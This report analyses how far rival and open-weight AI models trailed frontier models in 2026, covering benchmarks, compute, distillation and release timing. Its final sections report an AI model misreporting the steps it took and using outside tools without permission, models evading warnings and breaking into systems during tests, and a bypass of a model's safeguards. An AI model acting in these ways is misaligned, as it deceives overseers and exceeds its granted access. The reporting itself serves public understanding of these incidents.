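Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, improved most in those areas. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less* reports that the model scored 71.3 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, compared with 76.5 for Fable 5 and 77.4 for Sol. On the Intelligence Index, it tied with GPT-5.4, which was then four months old.

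In the autumn, Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The Full version scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the*. Opus 5.5 had been the first model to reach that level. Meta's comparison did not include Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests the announcement came before 9 November and Meta was less than seven weeks behind Opus 5.5. But Meta promoted the models for personal tasks, law, finance and health, so this is weak evidence about coding.

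### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon still mainly sell other developers' coding models, including Fable 5.2. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, also carries Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, as Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reported.

Microsoft announced its newest coding model, MAI Code 2, in November. In Microsoft's internal tests, the model achieved 96% of Opus 5.5's performance at a twentieth of the price, according to InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026). That percentage can't be converted into a time lag, especially if the tests are saturated. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) also describes a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding test.

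A claim Microsoft made in June also calls for caution. The company said its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on SWE-bench Pro, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). But The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026), using the wider set of published benchmarks, judged the model roughly equal to DeepSeek V3.2, which is much weaker than Opus 4.6.

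Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. On a software engineering test that Amazon built, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon also tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. On those tasks, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Amazon calls the previous generation, according to ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*.

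Independent scores are consistent with that description. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time, and found that Ergo reached the level of Fable 5 after 175 days.

| Developer | Model | Score | First to reach that level | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 56 on the Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably under 7 weeks |
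| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 61 on an older version of the Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 64 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (xAI's figure) | Claude Fable 5 or an earlier model | At least 104 days |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 2 | 96% of Opus 5.5's performance (Microsoft's figure) | – | Unknown |
| Amazon | Ergo | 323 on the Progress Index | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

### Estimates for open-weight models

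Apart from Ergo, the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, whose weights are private, range from about two to ten months.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the ECI, since January 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not published. It also found that the lag had grown since early 2025.

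Others found instead that the lag was shrinking. NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

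The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of catching up. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required its actual score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

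### One model, many lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. It was between a week and more than eight months behind, depending on the comparison. Most of the figures below come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and the Progress Index figure comes from Raschka.

| Comparison | Closed model | Kimi K3's lag |
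|---|---|---|
| Wins on 19 of 35 tests that Moonshot chose | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days |
| Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index, counted from the release of the weights | First closed model at K3's score | 95 days |
| ECI, preliminary score | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test | Still behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |
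| Projected date for reaching Mythos Preview's ECI score | Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 months |

K3's apparent lag depends on the reference model and the choice of tests. K3 beat Sol on most of Moonshot's 35 tests, but it beat Fable 5, which was a month older than Sol, on only 12, so it had not caught up with Fable 5. Moonshot's selection also included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. The Intelligence Index is independent, but agentic and short coding tasks, at which K3 was strong, make up 58% of it. The ECI shows a longer lag because it covers more kinds of ability.

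*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Using that date instead of the announcement date makes the lag about 11 days longer.

Training on public benchmark questions, or on very similar tasks, would explain why open-weight models do worse on private tests such as FrontierMath than on public ones. But the private results may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect the test questions, and faults in a host's setup can lower the scores.

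Even a good set of public tests can overstate how good a model is. In the SemiAnalysis study *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on a composite of four agentic benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

Including Mythos Preview, which had only a restricted release, does not change the lags in the first five rows, because K3 had only reached the level of older models. It does change the estimate of how long an open-weight developer will take to match the best existing model. scaling01 extrapolated Moonshot's past progress on the ECI and projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the restricted release, so the lag counted from then would be about ten months.

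Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that their four-month estimate is probably too low for this reason. But developers have always held models back for a time. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, whereas the delay for Fable 5 was about 114 days even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. Unreleased models therefore make the true lag longer than the estimate, but they aren't evidence that it is growing.

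The most reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in mid-2026 is four to six months. The lag was probably shorter for the everyday coding and office tasks that dominate the Intelligence Index.

### Will the gap close?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight developers have taken half as long to catch up in each new era of models. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the study treats as the start of the agentic era.

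That pattern is based on three eras and depends on the choice of model. GPT-5.2, which outscored Opus 4.5 on the study's tests, went unmatched for six months. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

The opposing view is that the leaders' growing spending on computing power will keep them ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that both sides can be right, depending on how ability is measured. It compares a leader that spends exponentially more on training with a follower on a fixed budget. Better chips and methods help both, so the follower's effective computing power also grows, but more slowly.

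Let *P(C)* be the score that a model reaches with effective computing power *C*. If the follower's power grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, the gap after *t* years is

gap = *P*(*bᵗC*) − *P*(*aᵗC*)

The gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing if the measure has a maximum, such as a percentage score, because both approach that maximum. Without a maximum, the gap usually persists. It disappears only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

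A follower can catch up with the leader on one measure while falling further behind on another. Suppose the leader makes an error in 0.1% of steps and the follower in 0.4%, and that any error ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the leader succeeds 99.0% of the time and the follower 96.1%. Their 50% time horizons are about 693 and 173 steps. Later the leader cuts its error rate to 0.01% and the follower to 0.08%. Their success rates on the ten-step task rise to 99.9% and 99.2%, which shrinks the gap from 2.9 percentage points to 0.7. But their horizons grow to about 6,930 and 866 steps, so the leader's is now eight times as long as the follower's, up from four times.

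This helps explain why scaling01 got different forecasts from two indexes. If current trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, which has a maximum of 100, but would never catch up on the ECI, which has no maximum.

The relevant measure depends on how long the agent has to work unsupervised. A programmer who checks its work every few hours wants it to be reliable on tasks of that length, and a cheaper open-weight model may soon be good enough. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone for a week will keep benefiting as models become able to complete longer tasks.

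The model of Fogelson and colleagues describes the long run, and its assumptions may not hold. A gap that eventually closes can widen for years first. If sales stop growing fast enough to pay for larger training runs, the leaders' advantage in computing power could shrink. If the leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers will improve more slowly. Open-weight developers are not on fixed budgets, as the size of K3 shows, and some of their progress may come from distillation.

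Computing power also limits how many customers followers can serve. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the weights eases that shortage by letting other companies run the model on their own chips.

The newest releases suggest that open-weight models are keeping up. In July, scaling01 predicted that people would stop saying Chinese models were catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Raschka found that it had reached Fable 5.1's level on the Progress Index with a lag of 64 days, a month shorter than K3's. Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337. Amazon's Ergo scored only 323 in December, although Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot.

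## Why can rivals match one another's models?

A developer can match a rival by learning from its model or by doing similar work at the same time, and the causes differ between developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. That was too little time to copy the model, and OpenAI's customers and staff could not simply buy access to it. The two companies must already have been working towards similar capabilities. Developers that trail by months, such as Moonshot, have more opportunity to learn from finished models.

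### Computing power

Models get better fairly predictably as training compute (the number of calculations used in training) increases, and anyone with enough money can rent the computers needed, as Anthropic does from Google.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from, and then fitted this equation:

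log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period term captures improvements in method that reached the whole field. The developer term is the "secret sauce", an advantage that shows up across one company's models. The remainder is specific to a single model.

According to this equation, ten times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, but twice as much raises it only to 56%. A rival with half the leader's compute can therefore stay close.

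The study's three main figures measure different things:

- **Nearly 5,000 times** is the growth in compute between the best model in the first part of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Growth on that scale would by itself account for the whole rise in the top score, from 30% to 85%.
- **7.5 times** is the gain from shared methods. A developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than a developer in early 2023.
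- **Up to 61 times** is the difference in efficiency between developers. It compares the most efficient large companies with a group of small developers, so it is not a gap between rivals at the frontier.

The study's coefficients imply that xAI was about 13 times as efficient as the small developers, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. The most efficient of the four was only about twice as efficient as the least. In a smaller sample of large models, the gap was closer to sevenfold. The estimates are very uncertain, but none of the four seems to have had a secret method that a rival couldn't offset with more compute.

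The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates how fast the frontier moved. When Meta released Llama 2, OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a better model. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, even the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a composite score almost twice Llama 2's. Some of the increase therefore reflects the difference between Meta's spending and OpenAI's.

A developer needs far less compute to match an old level of performance than the first developer needed to reach it. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues attribute the fall about equally to shared methods and to methods that individual developers keep secret.

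These results may not apply to coding agents. The study leaves out reasoning models, relies on outside estimates of compute for the large closed models, and ends before most of the agentic models came out. With ten reasoning models added, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Methods, staff and proof that something works

Shared methods spread partly through published research. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one developer makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. For reasoning models, much of the information was already public, because every major lab was publishing research on the approach by mid-2024. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. R1 started 12 points behind on the study's composite score, compared with 36 points for the first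 open-weight contender of the previous era.

Followers still depend on others for many big ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute for experiments. Epoch AI expects developers with little compute to find new methods more slowly, and so to replicate what others have found.

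Rivals may obtain some of a company's methods illegally. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Staff who change jobs can legally take much know-how with them, including a sense of which experiments are not worth repeating. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers who left Meta helped found the French developer Mistral. Hiring can also reveal a company's direction. Cloutier and colleagues count OpenAI's recruitment of the researcher Noam Brown among the early signs that it was working on reasoning.

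Staff movement probably helps American developers keep up with one another more than it helps Chinese developers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These examples show that people move, but not how many months a new employer saves as a result.

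A released model also proves that a result is possible, which removes some of the risk for other developers. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions and only one works. A developer that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. A rival that learns which solution works needs only one. If the rival learns only that a working solution is among the ten, it still needs 5.5 attempts on average, but it can justify paying for all ten. The effect of knowing that a result is possible is hard to measure, because a release usually comes with other clues about how the developer did it.

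### Distillation

Distillation saves a follower the work of producing good training examples. The follower sends tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a form of synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

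*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports how much a weak model, the small open-weight Llama-3.2-3B, gained from training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training only on questions and final answers. On a harder mathematics test, final answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and worked solutions added at most another five points. The near-zero starting scores suggest that, before this training, the model often failed even to answer in the required form. A developer close to the frontier would have much less to gain.

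In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said all three campaigns focused on agentic reasoning, tool use or coding. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

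The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table shows the five with the clearest totals. These totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Developer | Period (2026) | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
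| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the material to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic can count traffic on its own service, but it can't tell from those counts how much the rival models improved. The company also competes with the developers it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China.

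The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It said that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper for such companies, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The country's commerce ministry replied that distillation is common practice, including among American companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

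At least one American developer has trained a model on a rival's outputs. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in fine-tuning its model Inkling. That was lawful use of an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their outputs.

The argument over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace a model's abilities to distillation. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days. He was counting from Fable 5's return to the market on 1 July, but Anthropic had first released it on 9 June, 36 days before K3.

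Even 36 days is very little time to train a model of that size from scratch. But a developer can add distilled material late in training and can collect it from older models. The campaigns Anthropic described in September mainly targeted its Opus models, and only one involved Fable. The employee's reply is therefore a good argument against Fable 5 being the main source of K3's abilities, but not against distillation in general.

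Several observers think distillation helps but isn't decisive. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, argues that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the ability to distill would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers, because the large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

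Coding agents are also hard to imitate. A student model learns from a teacher that makes few mistakes, so its training data has few examples of how to recover from the mistakes the student will make. Small errors then accumulate over a long job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can therefore approach the leader's benchmark scores without learning to recover from mistakes as well as the leader does.

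Followers can avoid part of this problem by using the stronger model to help with reinforcement learning, in which their own model is trained on its own attempts, including its mistakes. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that Z.ai had it write tasks and solutions, all of which can be used in this kind of training.

Distillation has probably shortened the lag for some Chinese developers, by an unknown amount. It does not explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep matching one another, which is more likely due to compute and shared methods.

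### Benchmarks as a common target

Public benchmarks also keep developers close by showing all of them what to improve. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat this as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics, and wants to win as many comparisons with rivals as it can for the money:

payoff = average over rivals of [Σ weight × chance of winning] − cost of investment

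The sum covers all the abilities, and each ability's weight is its importance on the leaderboard. When two developers are level, each has a one-half chance of winning, and a developer's chance rises with its lead.

If the returns to investment diminish, a developer that is behind in coding can gain more than the leader from the same amount of work on coding, so the gap may close. But developers need not become identical. In one of the paper's examples, two abilities count equally and each developer is four times as productive at a different one. Each can do best by investing only in the ability it is good at.

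The researchers compared this theory with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. For 12 developers, they measured how far each one's best model trailed the best rival model in eight categories, and how much the developer's next flagship improved. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

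The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. On this kind of scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of comparisons between them.

Some of this apparent catching up could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a model should be rated 1,400 but gets 1,390 because of a few unlucky votes. Its gap to the leader looks 10 points larger than it is. If its successor is no better but is correctly rated 1,400, the same unlucky votes that widened the gap also make the successor look like a 10-point improvement.

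Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the published uncertainty of the ratings, which lowered their estimate only from 4.87 points to 4.80. They then randomly divided 116,257 votes into two halves and rated the same models separately on each, so any improvement from one half to the other had to be luck. A 10-point larger gap went with only about one point of false improvement, far too little to explain the result. These votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

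The check accounts for luck in voting but not in training. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer can differ about 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. If one model turns out unusually weak at coding, its successor will probably do better even without rivals. Raman and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that a stronger rival did not predict a stronger next model once they accounted for the developer's previous score. Developers do catch up, but competition may not be the cause, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that leaderboards cause it.

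Developers kept some distinct strengths even as their overall ratings converged. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long queries. Google and Meta were relatively strong at creative writing and weak at coding and mathematics, which is consistent with Google's trouble with coding agents.

Customers also spread their use more widely. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the "effective number" of developers grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure accounts for how evenly usage is divided. Two developers with half the usage each count as two, but if one has 90% and the other 10%, they count as only 1.2. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and it sometimes chooses the model for the customer.

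### What could stop rivals from catching up?

A shortage of chips is the most obvious obstacle to matching a rival's model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Scarce chips would also limit distillation, which Anthropic says requires advanced chips when done at scale. But a shortage that affects everyone could make matching easier. If the leaders can no longer increase their compute quickly, they will have to rely more on new methods, which rivals may be able to copy.

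Secrecy could slow followers too. Developers can publish less and show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, although *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learns something from summaries. Restricted release seems more effective against distillation. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the public could use. However, restricting release loses sales, and it did not prevent OpenAI from reaching a similar level.

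Legal penalties are another option for deterring distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model in which a large enough penalty always works if the leader can detect distillation reliably. But detection is imperfect, and an American penalty may be hard to enforce against a company in China. Followers can also distill from other models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely increasingly on strong open-weight models, which would make access to Claude or GPT less important.

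The most serious possibility is that a developer's AI speeds up its research so much that rivals cannot keep pace. Anthropic tells investors that each of its models helps build the next. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is consistent with this possibility, though more compute could also explain it. A developer can also use its best model before anyone else. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before customers could buy a model of the same class.

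Faster research would widen the gap in scores between a leader and a follower, but the follower would not necessarily fall further behind in time. If a developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower that is two months behind will speed up two months after the leader does and stay two months behind. It will fall further behind if it has too few chips to run as many research agents as the leader did at the same stage.

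Followers can also use the leader's models to speed up their own research. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training environments and to study new model designs. A leader that sells its best model gives rivals some of the research speedup it gets from that model itself, unless it blocks them from using the model for research.

The record up to the autumn of 2026 shows no developer far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on most measures within five months, despite Anthropic's early access to the model. Google fell behind in coding even though AI was writing about 75% of its production code by July. On LM Arena, the leading models were closer together in September 2026 than two years earlier. But LM Arena's voters judge short answers and may not notice differences that matter in week-long research projects. An advantage from automated research could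 also appear inside a company well before it appears in a released model.

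## What decides when a model is released?

A developer's own staff use an early version of a model first, then selected outsiders get access, and finally a general release lets anyone pay to use it. A shortage of chips, an unfinished safeguard or a government order can delay any of these steps, so two developers with equally good models may release them months apart.

### From internal use to general release

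Anthropic's Mythos class is the best-documented case. Before letting most of its staff use Claude Mythos Preview, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, its first such review before internal use. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 26 March, a leaked draft announcement revealed that training was complete, and Anthropic confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic gave the model a restricted release on 7 April and put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release 63 days later, on 9 June.

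| Date (2026) | Who could use the newest Mythos-class model | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| By 26 March | A few early-access customers | 30 |
| 7 April | More than 40 selected organisations | 42 |
| 9 June | Any paying customer (Fable 5) | 105 |
| 12 June | No customers, after a US government order | 108 |
| 26 June | Some US organisations, with government approval (Mythos 5) | 122 |
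| 1 July | Any paying customer again (Fable 5) | 127 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Anthropic spent some of those 63 days building that model rather than just holding back a finished product. It has not said when the model was ready. The date when a model first "exists" is vague in any case, because developers keep training after the first usable version.

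Even after Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on general release, people needed a $100-a-month subscription to use it in the Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

### Enough chips to serve customers

A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it for users. In the leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it planned to make the model much more efficient before any general release (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, under half of what Mythos Preview had cost. Price is only a rough guide to cost, but the lower price suggests that Anthropic had made some progress on efficiency.

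Capacity then determined who could use Fable 5 and for how long. Anthropic gave customers who pay per token full access from the first day. Subscribers would have it at no extra charge until 22 June and then need to buy credits, unless the company found enough capacity to extend the offer. The two groups differ because heavier use earns Anthropic more from customers who pay per token but not from subscribers, who pay a fixed fee. If an agent wrote 3 million tokens for a subscriber paying $100 a month, that output alone would cost $150 at the listed price.

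Serving costs probably account for some of the 63 days, though Anthropic's public explanation in April was mainly about hacking. Many users complained that spring that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was moving its chips to Mythos. The company denied making any changes for that purpose, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*.

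### Safety tests and safeguards

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. The company noted that its written policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction.

For a general release, Anthropic wanted classifiers that could reliably block dangerous requests. It first tried out cybersecurity safeguards on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Outside hackers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

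A developer can release a model sooner if it accepts cruder safeguards. Blocking nearly all biology questions is easier than carefully training a classifier to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. Anthropic chose the cruder method for Fable 5 because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Accepting this restriction helped Anthropic give programmers a frontier model in June.

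Safety concerns slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the top level in its internal safety policy. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. By then it had confirmed the critical rating and strengthened the model's protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra would have needed some testing anyway, so the delay was probably shorter than 27 days.

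Anthropic took a different position that month, insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the first account in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

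Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reported that Jain told the Journal the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that she told the BBC it also sometimes acted without permission, for example by using outside tools and services. Both faults are serious in an agentic coding model. A programmer who returns to a long job after several hours depends on the agent's report, and a false claim that the tests passed could result in broken software reaching customers.

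OpenAI kept the cancelled model's pretrained base model and planned to correct the deceptive behaviour with reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 counts as the replacement, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on the day in October when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

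OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, just after the cancellation. In one safety test, Sol still tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4% for its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. OpenAI was evidently willing to sell a model with known faults, so it may have objected to GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because Astra was worse than the model it would have replaced, though Jain was describing different tests.

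The cancellation is strong evidence that a safety finding can stop a launch, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic. But the company was under unusual pressure. Its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, it had just apologised to Australia for one such case, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new models without outside safety standards. It had also suspended training of its most powerful models after a separate incident. Releasing a model known to act without permission would have been riskier that week than usual.

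### Government action

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided their own release dates. An executive order of 2 June then called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

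Giving the government early access to a model need not delay its release if the government and the developer run their tests at the same time. Early access could delay the release by up to 30 days if officials also want to test the finished safeguards, because those are often the last part to be ready.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

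The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this revealed no special danger, because every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

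According to Anthropic, Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is unclear why the government withdrew the model. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the case, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the flaw.

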